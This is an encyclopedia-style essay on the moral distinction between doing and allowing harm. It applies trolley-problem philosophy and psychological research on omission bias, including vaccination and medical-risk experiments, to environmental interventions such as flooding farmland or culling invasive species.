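# Acts, omissions and the trolley problem in environmental intervention

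## The trolley problem and the distinction between doing and allowing harm

An environmental intervention is a deliberate change to weather, climate, waters, species or ecosystems, made to prevent a harm. For example, engineers may open a spillway and flood farmland to keep a river out of a city, or a conservation agency may poison the rats on an island so that its seabirds survive. Such interventions tend to harm some who would otherwise have been safe, as the farms would have stayed dry if nobody had opened the spillway. If a measure would harm some but spare more, does it count against the measure that someone would be doing harm, rather than only allowing it by holding back?

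Many people think the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters morally. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s over whether they are right, largely through invented cases about runaway trolleys (trams, in British usage), known together as the trolley problem. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, extends the problem to the question of whether one may turn a flood away from a large city and toward a country town with few people in it. She also defends the use of artificial cases, which philosophers design, as scientists design experiments, to reveal differences between theories that have the same implications for most of ordinary life.

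### The driver, the surgeon and the bystander

The philosopher Philippa Foot began the discussion in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). She imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two narrow tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. Anyone on the track the tram enters will die. She compared this driver with a judge facing rioters who hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime. Nobody knows who the real culprit is, and the judge can save the hostages only by framing and executing an innocent man. In both cases, one person would die instead of five. Foot thought it plain that the driver should steer toward the one workman, but she observed that most people are appalled at what the judge would have to do.

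Foot's explanation distinguishes negative duties, to refrain from injuring people, from positive duties, to bring them aid. The driver has negative duties to both the five and the one. He cannot fulfil both, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge, however, would be injuring someone in order to bring aid, and Foot argued that people generally have a stronger duty not to interfere with one another than to help. This holds even for the strictest positive duties, so a parent may not commit murder to get food for starving children.

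Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced Foot's judge with a surgeon. Five patients will die today without transplants: two need a lung each, two need a kidney each and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for a check-up, but he refuses the surgeon's request for his organs. Everyone Thomson asked about the two cases said that the driver may turn the trolley but the surgeon may not operate. Foot's account fits both verdicts, because the surgeon must choose between killing one person and letting five die, while the driver kills someone whichever way the trolley goes.

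In Thomson's next version of the case, the trolley's brakes have failed and the driver has fainted. A bystander stands next to a switch that would send the trolley onto the side track, where it would kill one workman. He must choose between killing one person and letting five die. The surgeon faces the same choice, but Thomson thought it permissible for the bystander to throw the switch. In a survey cited by Nye (2014) in *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants*, 90 per cent of respondents judged the diversion permissible and 92 per cent condemned the transplant. If these majorities are right, the difference between killing and letting die cannot by itself explain why the surgeon may not perform the transplant.

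Perhaps the surgeon's fault is that he uses the young man. Thomson tested for this by asking whether the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished just before the agent began. The bystander could, but the surgeon could not. Her loop variant, however, undermines the test. In it, the side track curves back to join the main one, and only the body of a heavy man standing on it will stop the trolley before it comes round and hits the five, so the bystander now needs the man there. Thomson granted that some people feel more discomfort about this case, but she could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference.

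Thomson's own solution looks at how the agent saves the five. The bystander redirects an existing threat from the five to one person, rather than creating a new threat, and does so by means that do not in themselves violate anyone's rights. Thomson illustrated the contrast between redirection and creating a new threat with a hospital. If lethal fumes are drifting from the building next door toward a room with five patients, one may deflect them toward a room with a single patient. But if a ceiling is about to fall on the five, one may not hold it up with a machine whose fumes will kill a sixth patient down the corridor.

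Thomson includes the condition about means to account for the footbridge case. A very heavy man is leaning over the railing of a bridge above the track, and shoving him into the trolley's path would stop it. This would also make the trolley threaten one person instead of five, but everyone Thomson asked thought it wrong. She argued that shoving a man off a bridge infringes his rights whatever happens next, whereas turning a trolley onto a side track would not wrong the workman there if it somehow missed him.

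Thomson set quite tight limits on the permission to divert the trolley. In one variant, a mayor has put picnic tables on a disused track and promised convalescents from the city hospital that no trolley will ever come down it. She thought it plain that this mayor may not throw the switch, although to her surprise some people disagreed. An agent's past wrongdoing does not widen what he may do either. A surgeon who carelessly or even maliciously ruined the five patients' organs will have killed them if they die, but he still may not cut up the young man to save them. This point bears on countries whose emissions caused the warming they might now try to offset.

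### Thomson's change of mind

In 2008 Thomson reversed her view that the bystander may turn the trolley onto the workman. Her new argument adds a second side track, where the bystander himself stands, so that he can turn the trolley onto the workman, turn it onto himself, or leave it alone. Thomson held that he may not sacrifice the workman to save the five when he could sacrifice himself instead, just as nobody may steal money to give to charity. He has no duty to give up his own life either, so he may let the five die. She thought the same holds when he cannot sacrifice himself, because someone who would not give up his own life cannot decently impose that sacrifice on a stranger who has not agreed to it. *Thomson's Trolley Switch* (Shaver 2011) describes her as having despaired of a solution and concluded that the problem did not need one.

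Several philosophers have resisted this argument. William FitzPatrick, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, replies that the comparison with theft is loaded, because stealing is wrong outside exceptional cases and the trolley looks like an exceptional case. Kamm adds that people are often permitted to impose burdens that they would not, and need not, volunteer to bear. A state may draft soldiers who had no duty to enlist. Someone may shield the five, knowing that the trolley will glance off toward another person, even if he would not have shielded them had he been that person.

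Kamm's stronger objection concerns the driver. Thomson had returned to Foot's view that the driver may kill one because he will otherwise kill five. If that were the whole explanation, the driver could also press a button that topples the heavy man from the bridge, or set off a bomb that stops the trolley and kills a bystander with a fragment. Kamm thinks he may do neither. The fact that he will otherwise kill five does not justify every way of killing one, so an account of the problem must cover how the one dies as well as who would be responsible for the five deaths. This seems right, but it does not settle the bystander's case.

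Nye accepts much of Thomson's new conclusion but finds her argument for it weak, because anyone who thinks diverting the trolley is permissible will also think it permissible in the three-option case. He instead tries to support the conclusion by transforming the trolley case into the transplant case through eleven small changes, each of which he takes to be morally irrelevant. He also cites a later example of Foot's in which rescuers could reach five drowning people only by driving over someone in the road. The death would be a side effect, yet running the person over seems about as bad as harvesting organs. Nye infers that either constraints on harming also apply to diverting the trolley or there are no such constraints, and he leans toward extending them. On that view, diverting a flood would need the same sort of justification as killing someone for their organs.

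### Two doctrines and how they sort the cases

These arguments rely on two general principles. The doctrine of doing and allowing is the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm, other things being equal. The doctrine of double effect is the view that harm intended as an end or a means is harder to justify than equal harm foreseen as a side effect.

Double effect is the much older idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence provided that he intends to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Catholic moral theology later added formal conditions, including that the bad effect must not be the means to the good one and that the good effect must be weighty enough to compensate for the bad. It is therefore never enough to say that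 a death was a side effect. Foot mentions merchants who knowingly sold poisonous oil for cooking and were murderers even though no death was part of their plan.

People easily confuse the two doctrines because the standard examples of doing harm are also examples of intending it. Roughley, in *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*, calls the distinctions orthogonal, since a person can aim at a result by doing nothing and can act while merely accepting a result. To show this, the table sorts the cases by both distinctions and adds three more examples from Foot. In the first, a hospital could save five patients by making a gas whose fumes will kill a sixth. In the second, a scarce drug will cure either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. In the third, someone withholds food from a beggar because medical researchers need bodies.

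| Case | Harm to the one | Role of that harm | If the agent chooses otherwise | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver steers toward the one | Done | Side effect | He kills five | Permitted |
| Bystander throws the switch | Done | Side effect | He lets five die | Permitted by most |
| Loop | Done | Means | He lets five die | Disputed |
| Footbridge | Done | Means | He lets five die | Forbidden |
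| Transplant | Done | Means | He lets five die | Forbidden |
| Hospital gas | Done | Side effect | The hospital lets five die | Forbidden |
| Drug goes to the five | Allowed | Side effect | The doctors let five die | Permitted |
| Beggar starves for research | Allowed | Means | Researchers lack a body | Forbidden |

Neither doctrine reproduces the last column of the table. Double effect distinguishes the switch case from the footbridge case, but it does not rule out the hospital gas, which is why Foot gave it only a subsidiary role. The distinction between doing and allowing harm explains the gas and drug cases, but not why the bystander may kill one person and the surgeon may not, since both would otherwise let five die.

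Double effect does capture a real moral difference. Foot noted that if the man on the track finds a foothold in the tunnel wall, the driver does not go on to kill him, whereas a judge whose victim proves hard to hang must see that he dies some other way. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences: The Doctrine of Double Effect*, argued that intended harm is especially offensive because it presumes that the victim is available for one's purposes. Most environmental interventions do not presume this about people. The engineers at the spillway, for example, would be glad to find the farms empty. The distinction between doing and allowing will therefore usually matter more than double effect when people are harmed, while programmes that set out to kill animals raise the question of intended harm directly.

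### The case for the distinction

Foot appealed first to ordinary judgment. She thought there was surely something wrong with most people in rich countries for letting others far away die of starvation, but that it would be nonsense to equate this with sending them poisoned food. In later articles, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she based the distinction on the sequence of events that leads to the harm. An agent does harm by starting the sequence or keeping it going when it would have stopped, and allows harm by failing to stop it or by removing an obstacle that would have stopped it. The distinction does not depend on bodily movement, since an actor can spoil a play by staying at home.

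Quinn (1989), in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences: The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, appeals to rights to explain why the distinction should matter. He argues that if others were permitted to injure or kill a person whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, he would be protected only when his loss was larger, and his own say would count for nothing. His body would in effect belong to the community. For it to be his, his refusal must be able to override the greater needs of others at least some of the time.

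Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this shows only that people need some protected rights. It doesn't explain why these should be rights against being harmed, when one might as well protect the upper half of the body and leave the lower half to the community. Fiona Woollard has tried to answer this objection with the idea of imposition, meaning that one person's needs or conduct intrude on what belongs to another. In her account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, someone who does harm starts an unbroken chain of events that ends in an unwanted effect on something that belongs to the victim. A rule that forbade people to allow harm would intrude in a different way, by requiring them to put their bodies and property at the service of others. If things are genuinely to belong to people, they need protection against both kinds of intrusion, through a constraint on doing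 harm and a limited permission to allow it.

Woollard's argument is probably the best available answer to the question Quinn left open. It covers belongings as well as bodies, so it applies to a farmer whose fields the authorities propose to flood. However, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), a review of her book, argues that her analysis cannot account for some clear cases of doing harm. It is harder to say how far an argument about what belongs to whom extends to animals or to a species.

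Kamm offers simpler evidence with a case in which five people are on each track. It seems clear that a bystander must leave the switch alone, whereas he should be indifferent if doing harm were no harder to justify than allowing it. Nobody is being used and the numbers are equal, so it is hard to see what else could explain the verdict except that throwing the switch would kill five people, while leaving it would let five die.

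### The case against it

James Rachels made the best-known attack on the distinction between doing and allowing harm in 1975, using a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones comes in meaning to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and stands by while he dies. Rachels took the cases to differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die. Since Smith seems no worse than Jones, Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and that ordinary killings are worse only because of things that usually go with them, such as motive.

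The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects the replies to this argument. Scott Hill denies that the two cases are properly matched, because Jones could have chosen between killing and letting die and Smith could not. Kamm doubts that the two men are on a par. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if his death could bring the child back to life. Shelly Kagan, himself a critic of the distinction, rejects the inference. It assumes that moral considerations simply add up, so that a factor that matters in one case must make the same difference in every case, but they may interact in other ways.

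Quinn's reply is the most useful for questions of policy. He argued that the doctrine concerns what it takes to justify an act, and that an unjustified letting die can be as wicked as an unjustified killing. The police need less justification than a private citizen to enter a house without permission, but an unjustified police raid is, if anything, worse than an unjustified entry by a private citizen. Smith and Jones have no justification at all, so their equal villainy is no evidence of how much justification each would have needed. Rachels's cases still show that letting someone die can be monstrous, but not that a public authority needs no better reason for flooding a town than for failing to save it.

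Jonathan Bennett's criticism goes deeper, because he asks what the distinction consists in. On his analysis, an agent is "positively relevant" to a harm, which roughly means that he does it, when most of the ways he could have behaved at the time would not have led to it. Someone who pours salt on a slug kills it, since nearly anything else he might have done would have left it alive. If he instead fails to lift the slug out of the path of a car, he allows its death, because it would have stayed there whatever else he did, with few exceptions. But the number of other ways a person could have moved hardly seems morally important. Bennett concluded that killing seems worse than letting die mainly because it is usually easier to avoid, and that the moral difference disappears when both are equally difficult to avoid.

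Critics reply that Bennett has analysed the wrong distinction. In one of Quinn's examples, if Henry keeps perfectly still, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Almost any movement would save Bill, so Bennett must count Henry's stillness as positive, although it looks like a case of allowing. In Howard-Snyder's counterexample, an assassin shoots his victim while a second gunman waits to fire if the first hesitates. The victim would have died whichever of most other things the assassin had done, so Bennett must count the shooting as negative, even though the assassin plainly killed the victim.

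Kagan challenges anyone who draws the distinction to produce a test that classifies cases correctly and also matters morally. On one candidate test, an agent does harm if the harm would not have happened had the agent never existed. This test gives the wrong result for a new king who refuses food to his starving younger brother. Without the king, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten, but the king has only allowed him to starve. On a narrower test, an agent does harm if the harm would not have happened had the agent reacted differently. This turns every allowing into a doing, since a drowning swimmer would have lived if the onlooker had not refused to help. Such tests need a baseline, the course of events against which an intervention is judged to harm or benefit someone, and it is not obvious how to choose one.

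Removing a barrier that protects people is hard to classify as doing or allowing harm, which matters in practice when the barrier is a levee. If a man leaps from a burning building toward a net and his enemy pulls the net away, the enemy seems to kill him. A doctor who unplugs one patient from a respirator to save five others seems more to be letting the one die. Jeff McMahan explains the difference by who provided the protection, whether it needs continuing effort, and whether it is already working. Others put the removal of barriers in a third category.

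Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill have raised a newer objection to the distinction. Everything anyone does has unforeseeable effects far into the future, and some of them will be harmful. If doing harm counts for more than allowing it, people should apparently do as little as possible, which is absurd. Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when the behaviour raises somebody's risk of harm, judged beforehand. Her reply seems adequate for ordinary errands, whose distant consequences might fall on anyone, but it does not excuse a project that predictably shifts risk onto an identifiable population.

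Kagan and Bennett have shown that the boundary between doing and allowing harm is hard to state, and no analysis so far gets every case right. But this does not show that the distinction is unimportant. The five-against-five case does not depend on a complete theory of what doing is.

### How much more should harm done count?

Even people who accept the doctrine of doing and allowing may disagree about its strength. A simple way to express the disagreement is a harm weight, w: how many units of harm prevented are needed to justify one unit of harm done. An act that prevents harm S and does harm H then passes if

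S > wH.

Suppose an intervention would prevent 1,000 deaths and cause 150. The ratio of S to H is about 6.7, so the intervention passes for anyone whose w is lower than that and fails for anyone whose w is higher.

A consequentialist judges acts by their outcomes alone, so acts and omissions count equally and w is 1. The intervention then passes by a margin of 850 lives.

A moderate deontologist thinks that harming people can be wrong even when it produces the better outcome, but that it is permissible when enough good is at stake. On this view, w is greater than 1 and finite. If saving five does not justify killing one in the transplant case, w must be at least 5 there. The literature offers little help in setting w more exactly, and neither Foot nor Nye gives a figure at which harming becomes permissible. Foot expressly declined to conclude that one may never injure one person to aid others,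 whatever the balance of good and evil, and she remarked that what we would do when a great many people were involved is another matter. Nye similarly characterises constraints on harming as strong reasons, with those against killing one decisively outweighing those for saving five.

For an absolutist, no value of S is large enough, and w is in effect infinite. Roughley explains that absolutists have needed the doctrine of double effect because, if killing is never justifiable, circumstances can easily arise in which every option is wrong. A special rule for side effects can avoid this. An absolutist who adopts it places an infinite weight on intended killing and a finite weight on killing foreseen as a side effect. A deontologist who is not an absolutist can take a milder view, as Quinn did, and require a stronger justification for harm as a means than for harm as a side effect.

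Some deontologists would reject the formula altogether. For Kamm, a constraint on harming takes priority over a greater good rather than being weighed against it, and people may pursue the greater good only in ways that respect the constraint. The formula can still represent which trades a person would accept, but it does not explain why. It also treats all ways of doing harm alike, although the trolley cases suggest that some are harder to justify than others.

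The bystander at the switch saves five people and kills one, as the surgeon would. With a weight of 5 or more, which the transplant case seems to require, he would not be permitted to act, but most people think he may. Thomson accounted for this in 1985 with what she called a "distributive exemption". The trolley will kill people whatever the bystander does. He makes an existing danger fall on fewer people and creates no new one. Thomson admitted that it was not clear to her why only this should be exempt.

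Kamm has suggested a reason why turning the trolley may be permissible. Because nothing else threatens the five, the trolley's moving away constitutes their being safe, rather than causing it as a bomb or a falling body might. The harm to the one person therefore results from the saving of the five itself, not from a separate means of saving them. In a contrasting case, a bystander can stop the first trolley only by driving a second one into it, and the second will run someone over on the way. Few people would approve of this, although the numbers are the same and the death is again a side effect.

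If some such account is correct, redirection avoids most of the weight that other harmful acts carry, but probably not all of it. The bystander should not turn the trolley if there are five people on each track, so w for redirection seems to be slightly above 1. The person on the side track also keeps his claims. Kamm holds that he may defend himself against someone who was entitled to turn the trolley toward him, even by sending it back.

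Much then depends on whether an intervention redirects a threat or makes a new one, and Thomson warned that we cannot define precisely what counts as the same threat. She thought it would be enough if we were unsure whether the agent may proceed in the same cases where we are unsure whether the threat is the same.

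## Experiments on how people judge harmful acts and omissions

Philosophers usually test the distinction between doing and allowing harm against their own judgments about a case, and perhaps those of a few colleagues. Since the 1980s, psychologists have put similar cases to larger groups and found that many people judge harmful omissions less severely than equally harmful acts. They named this tendency omission bias. The word "bias" implies that the tendency is an error, which anyone who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing will dispute. Experiments can show how common the tendency is and what strengthens it, but showing that it is wrong takes a moral argument.

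### The tennis player and the allergen

In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) looked for cases in which an act and an omission are alike in every other way that matters. In their best-known story, John, a club player, faces the professional Ivan Lendl in a tournament final. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing, and Ivan eats it and gets a stomach ache. In another, Ivan orders the dressing unprompted and John says nothing, although he knows that a warning would change Ivan's mind.

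Fifty-seven students at the University of Pennsylvania rated John's morality in each ending on a scale from 0 (not immoral at all) to -100. Thirty-seven of them, or 65 per cent, rated silence as less bad than recommending the dressing, and only one rated it as worse. A second story, about a witness who either lies to the police about a car accident or keeps quiet, gave nearly the same result. Among the students who drew a distinction, the average gap was about 28 points. The students saw the endings side by side and wrote down their reasons, so they can hardly have made the distinction by oversight. One explained that the silent John "doesn't plant the seed", he "just lets it grow".

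The students may have assumed that John wanted the harm more if he spoke up. Spranca and colleagues therefore rewrote the story so that John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it himself. Of 36 new students, 33 agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings. Ten of those 33 still judged the recommendation worse than the silence, and none judged the silence worse. This was a smaller share than before, but the researchers had also changed how they asked the question, so the drop may not be due to intention alone.

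The story closely resembles Rachels's cases of Smith and Jones, and Quinn's reply applies to it too. John has no justification in either ending, so the ratings do not show how much justification he would need. To measure that, an experiment needs cases in which someone can do harm to prevent greater harm.

Spranca and colleagues tested how people judge acts and omissions with a story about a train. Sam, a mechanic alone in a switching station, sees a train rolling toward some workmen and can switch it to another track where others are working. One track has three men on it and the other has two. The train may start out headed for either group, and Sam may switch it or not, so there are four possible endings, which 32 students ranked usably. Twenty-one thought it worse to switch the train onto three men than to leave it rolling toward three. When the train would end up headed for two men,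 ten preferred that Sam switch it onto them and nine preferred that he leave it on course. Four students ranked switching the train from three men to two no higher than letting it run on toward the three, so for them preventing harm to three men did not justify harming two.

In a medical version, 48 people considered an infection with a 20 per cent chance of causing permanent brain damage. A treatment would remove that risk but had a 15 per cent chance of causing the same damage. Participants also rated cases with the two figures swapped, answering in turn as a physician, a patient and a public health official. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from -100 (the worst possible decision) to 100 (the best).

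| Decision-maker | Do nothing (20% risk) | Treat (15% risk) | Do nothing (15% risk) | Treat (20% risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | -38.0 | 53.4 | 62.9 | -51.5 |
| Patient | -34.9 | 48.8 | 60.5 | -51.9 |
| Health official | -38.4 | 45.6 | 62.1 | -68.1 |

Across all the cases, doing nothing scored 16 points higher than treating. People who imagined themselves as the public official were no readier to act than the others. Their gap was the widest, at 23 points compared with 11 for the physician role, although the difference between roles was not statistically significant. Most respondents still preferred the safer option whether or not it required action. They favoured doing nothing over a safer treatment in only 13 per cent of comparisons and made the opposite mistake in 2 per cent.

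### Vaccines and the risk people will accept

Ritov and Baron's *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990) reported an experiment about vaccinating a child, and Baron and Ritov's *Reference points and omission bias* (1994) describes the design. Subjects imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. Subjects stated the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate. Anyone concerned only with the child's survival should accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. Most subjects answered well below 9, and these reluctant subjects averaged about 5. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

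These answers correspond to values of the harm weight, w. A vaccine that prevents ten deaths and causes five is barely acceptable to someone whose w is 2, so the reluctant subjects had a w of about 2 on average. For those who would accept no risk, w was in effect infinite.

But in the vaccine case, unlike the trolley problem, the same child faces both risks. A parent who refuses a vaccine with a risk of 6 in 10,000 leaves the child exposed to a risk of 10 in 10,000, and nobody else gains or loses. Quinn's appeal to rights does not support a choice that is worse for the person it is meant to protect. The reluctance to vaccinate is therefore better evidence of a real error than the refusal to push a man off a bridge.

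People's answers changed greatly with the details of the story. Ritov and Baron found still greater reluctance to vaccinate when the deaths from the vaccine would fall on a "risk group", even though the overall probability was the same and no test could show which children belonged to it. Baron and Ritov report that the bias shrank sharply when the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. This suggests that people object mainly to killing someone who would otherwise have lived, which is also what happens to the farmer below the spillway.

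In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (1994), Asch, Baron and colleagues looked for the same tendency in parents' real decisions. They mailed 200 surveys to subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against vaccination against pertussis (whooping cough). According to Baron and Ritov, mothers who showed omission bias also tended to resist the vaccine. Readers of such a magazine are unlikely to be typical parents, and distrust of vaccines may have shaped their answers to the hypothetical questions.

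### A challenge to the vaccine result

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, argued that this research had not shown that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate, or that such reluctance would be a bias. They put the choice to 103 undergraduates and 192 other adults, and a clear majority of each group chose to vaccinate when the vaccine and the disease were equally risky. After further experiments, they concluded that the earlier measures could make it look as if most people opposed vaccination when most did not. Respondents seemed to be guided by the regret they expected to feel if things went badly, which led some to favour the vaccine and others to refuse it. Few mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choices.

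There is independent evidence that the way people are asked affects their judgments. Ritov and Baron used a matching task, in which people supply the number that would make two options equally good. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reports that matching led participants to rely on figures for a treatment's effectiveness, while choosing or rating drew their attention to how much patients would suffer. If anything, matching should weaken omission bias, because it makes people attend to the numbers, but a value of w obtained by one method may not hold for another.

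Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, replied with new data that showed omission bias under what they considered appropriate methods. They also tested whether people were merely favouring whatever is normal, and found such a preference, but it was too small to explain the bias. They conceded that some people showed the opposite tendency, a bias toward action, and that much of the effect seemed to depend on whether the agent caused the harm directly rather than on action as such. But they maintained that omission bias would be a concern even if only a substantial minority showed it.

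These positions are largely compatible, since most people may vaccinate when the vaccine is as risky as the disease while a minority refuses even at half that risk. Most of Connolly and Reb's participants had a w of 1 or less in that case, so it would be wrong to describe the public as generally unwilling to act. But a minority's refusal can matter a great deal when a measure depends on nearly everyone's cooperation.

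### How large is the effect?

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis and witness experiments with 313 Americans recruited online, registering their plans in advance. They showed each participant only one ending of each story, to answer the complaint that the effect appears only when people can compare an act with an omission. Participants again judged the acts more immoral than the omissions, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the witness story. They also awarded the victims more compensation for harmful acts.

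Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 49 effects from 21 samples in 13 articles. The overall effect was g = 0.45, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. Here g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, then, people rated harmful acts a little less than half a standard deviation worse than matching omissions.

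Ratings of harmful acts and omissions still overlap a great deal. If ratings are normally distributed and g is 0.45, a person rating a harmful act will be harsher than a randomly chosen person rating the matching omission about 62 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. At the ends of the confidence interval, the figure is 54 or 71 per cent. The distinction therefore affects many judgments, but knowing only that a harm came from an act does little to predict how a given person will judge it. The value of g also does not measure how much harm people would allow in order to avoid causing harm themselves. A group could rate harmful acts as much worse than omissions and still think acting is justified if it saves even a few lives on balance.

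The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. This matters for policy because someone may condemn an official who floods a town more harshly than one who fails to save it, yet flood it themselves in the same position. The effect also seemed to vary with the agent's role and the study's design, but there were too few studies to be definite.

The effect's existence is more certain than its size. Tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, were mixed, and the effect persisted after most corrections. The choice of statistical model may affect the estimated size more. An earlier version of the analysis, which Yeung presented in *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, also drew on 21 samples from 13 articles, but gave a g of 0.80 under one model and 0.74 under another.

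For comparison, people also judge the same outcome differently when an experimenter describes it as lives saved rather than lives lost. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments and found an effect of 0.50 in studies that showed each group only one description. Correcting for publication bias reduced it to 0.22. Omission bias therefore seems similar in size to the effect of wording. This does not make the two equally irrational, because two descriptions of one outcome cannot deserve different verdicts, while it is disputed whether an act and an omission do.

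### Why people judge acts more harshly

Most students in the tennis experiment explained their judgments in terms of causation. Of 26 who showed omission bias and gave clear answers about John's causal role, 22 said that he did more to cause the stomach ache when he recommended the dressing, and that this justified their harsher judgment. Of 15 who showed no bias, nine said their reason was that they saw no causal difference between the endings. Spranca and colleagues thought the first group was mistaken. They argued that all that matters is whether a different choice by John would have changed the outcome, and it would have in both endings. On Foot's account of doing and allowing, however, the 22 had noticed a real difference.

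Jamison and colleagues tried to measure perceived causation with a numerical scale and found a small difference between acts and omissions, of 0.21 to 0.27 standard deviations. However, they asked whether the actor "understood" that his or her behaviour would affect the victim. This seems closer to a question about foresight, so the result is weak evidence about causation. Participants also saw the acts as more intentional, although John wants Ivan to fall ill in every ending.

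Better evidence comes from experiments that keep the act and the numbers fixed and change only how the harm comes about. Baron and Goodwin (2020) review several in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*. In one, the same proportion of children died after vaccination, either because the vaccine killed them or because it failed to protect them. People were much more opposed to vaccinating when the vaccine killed them. A simple dislike of action cannot explain this, because vaccinating is an act in both versions.

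Royzman and Baron's missile experiment, which Baron and Goodwin also describe, is closer to the trolley problem. A missile is heading for a large airliner. A commander can put a small plane in the missile's path, or can tell the airliner to turn, in which case the missile will hit a small plane behind the airliner. People preferred telling the airliner to turn. They strongly preferred doing nothing to using the small plane as a shield, but only slightly preferred doing nothing to telling the airliner to turn. Royzman and Baron interpreted this as a difference between direct and indirect causation. However, using the small plane as a shield also uses the people in it as a means, as in the footbridge case, while turning the airliner harms them as a side effect. The results therefore fit the doctrine of double effect as well as they fit an account based on causation.

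Another group of explanations concerns what people compare an act with. People may use the result of doing nothing as a baseline, counting an act's harms as losses and its benefits as gains. If losses count for more than equal gains, an act has to prevent more harm than it causes for people to accept it. Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains would have a w of 2, about the average for the reluctant subjects in the vaccine experiment. But Baron and Ritov pointed out in 1994 that this cannot explain the subjects who would accept no risk from the vaccine, unless those subjects give gains no weight.

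A related idea is that people react more strongly to the results of acts than to those of omissions, whether the results are good or bad. Baron and Ritov asked 62 students in Israel to compare two investors who ended the year with the same money, one after switching shares and the other after keeping them. When the other choice would have paid better, 68 per cent thought that the investor who had kept his shares would feel better. When the other choice would have paid worse, only 39 per cent thought so. Ritov and Baron (1995), in *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, found a similar pattern in judgments about changing a production process. People thought it better to change the process than to leave it alone, until they learned that leaving it alone would have turned out better still. Anyone who acts on an uncertain forecast therefore risks harsh judgment if the forecast proves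 wrong.

Some of Spranca and colleagues' students said instead that Ivan was responsible for asking what was in the dressing. If this is a general reason for excusing omissions, it should carry less weight for an official whose job is to protect people. Yeung and colleagues found some indication that the effect depends on the agent's role, but the medical ratings for the health official do not show such a pattern.

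Social norms could explain the difference too, because most legal and moral rules forbid acts and few require people to prevent harm. One possible reason is that acts are usually cheaper to punish. If someone drops litter on a beach, a rule against littering makes one person liable, while a rule requiring people to pick up litter would make everyone who walked past it liable.

Experimenters have tested this idea in a game played for money. Some players could press a button that gained them 40 units and cost a victim 120, and others could pay 40 units to undo the loss. A bystander then proposed fines, which took effect if the victim agreed. By varying the number of players in each role, the experimenters could make it cheaper to punish either those who had acted or those who had failed to help. Cost had a modest effect, about half as large as the effect of the distinction between acts and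 omissions, so efficiency is at best a small part of the explanation. Players who thought it equally fair to punish both kinds of behaviour came close to fining them equally, which supports an explanation based on norms. But they answered the fairness question after the game and may have been justifying their earlier choices.

### Is it a dislike of acting or a moral rule?

In the standard trolley case, a person who refuses to turn the trolley may be following a rule against killing or may simply prefer to do nothing. In 2017, Bertram Gawronski and colleagues proposed a statistical model to separate these two explanations, called the CNI model after consequences, norms and inaction. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews the research that uses it. Each dilemma has four versions, in which acting does either more good than harm or more harm than good, and a moral norm either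 forbids or requires the act. In one dilemma, a hospital director must decide whether to give an infected student a drug that will stop a virus from spreading but will kill her. In the versions where a norm requires action, the student will die unless the director lets her out of quarantine to go home for treatment.

The model assumes that a person judges by consequences with probability C. If not, he or she follows the norm with probability N, and otherwise chooses inaction with probability I. When acting would do more good than harm but a norm forbids it, the probability of refusing to act is

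(1 - C)[N + (1 - N)I].

This expression mixes the influence of the norm with that of inaction. If consequences and the norm both favour acting, the probability of refusing is only (1 - C)(1 - N)I. Researchers can use refusals in such cases, where there seems to be no good reason to refuse, to estimate I separately.

Baron and Goodwin object to the idea behind the model as well as its execution. Under a principle such as "first, do no harm", people should avoid harmful acts even when those acts would prevent greater harm. Someone who follows it consistently will refuse to act in many dilemmas, and Baron and Goodwin see little sense in counting this as a general preference for inaction rather than respect for a moral rule. They also doubt that anyone can reverse the roles of act and omission while keeping the norm equally strong. The rule against killing a patient for his organs is much stricter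 than any rule requiring one to stop another surgeon from doing so. Stopping a colleague also has consequences of its own, such as retaliation or damage to the chain of command.

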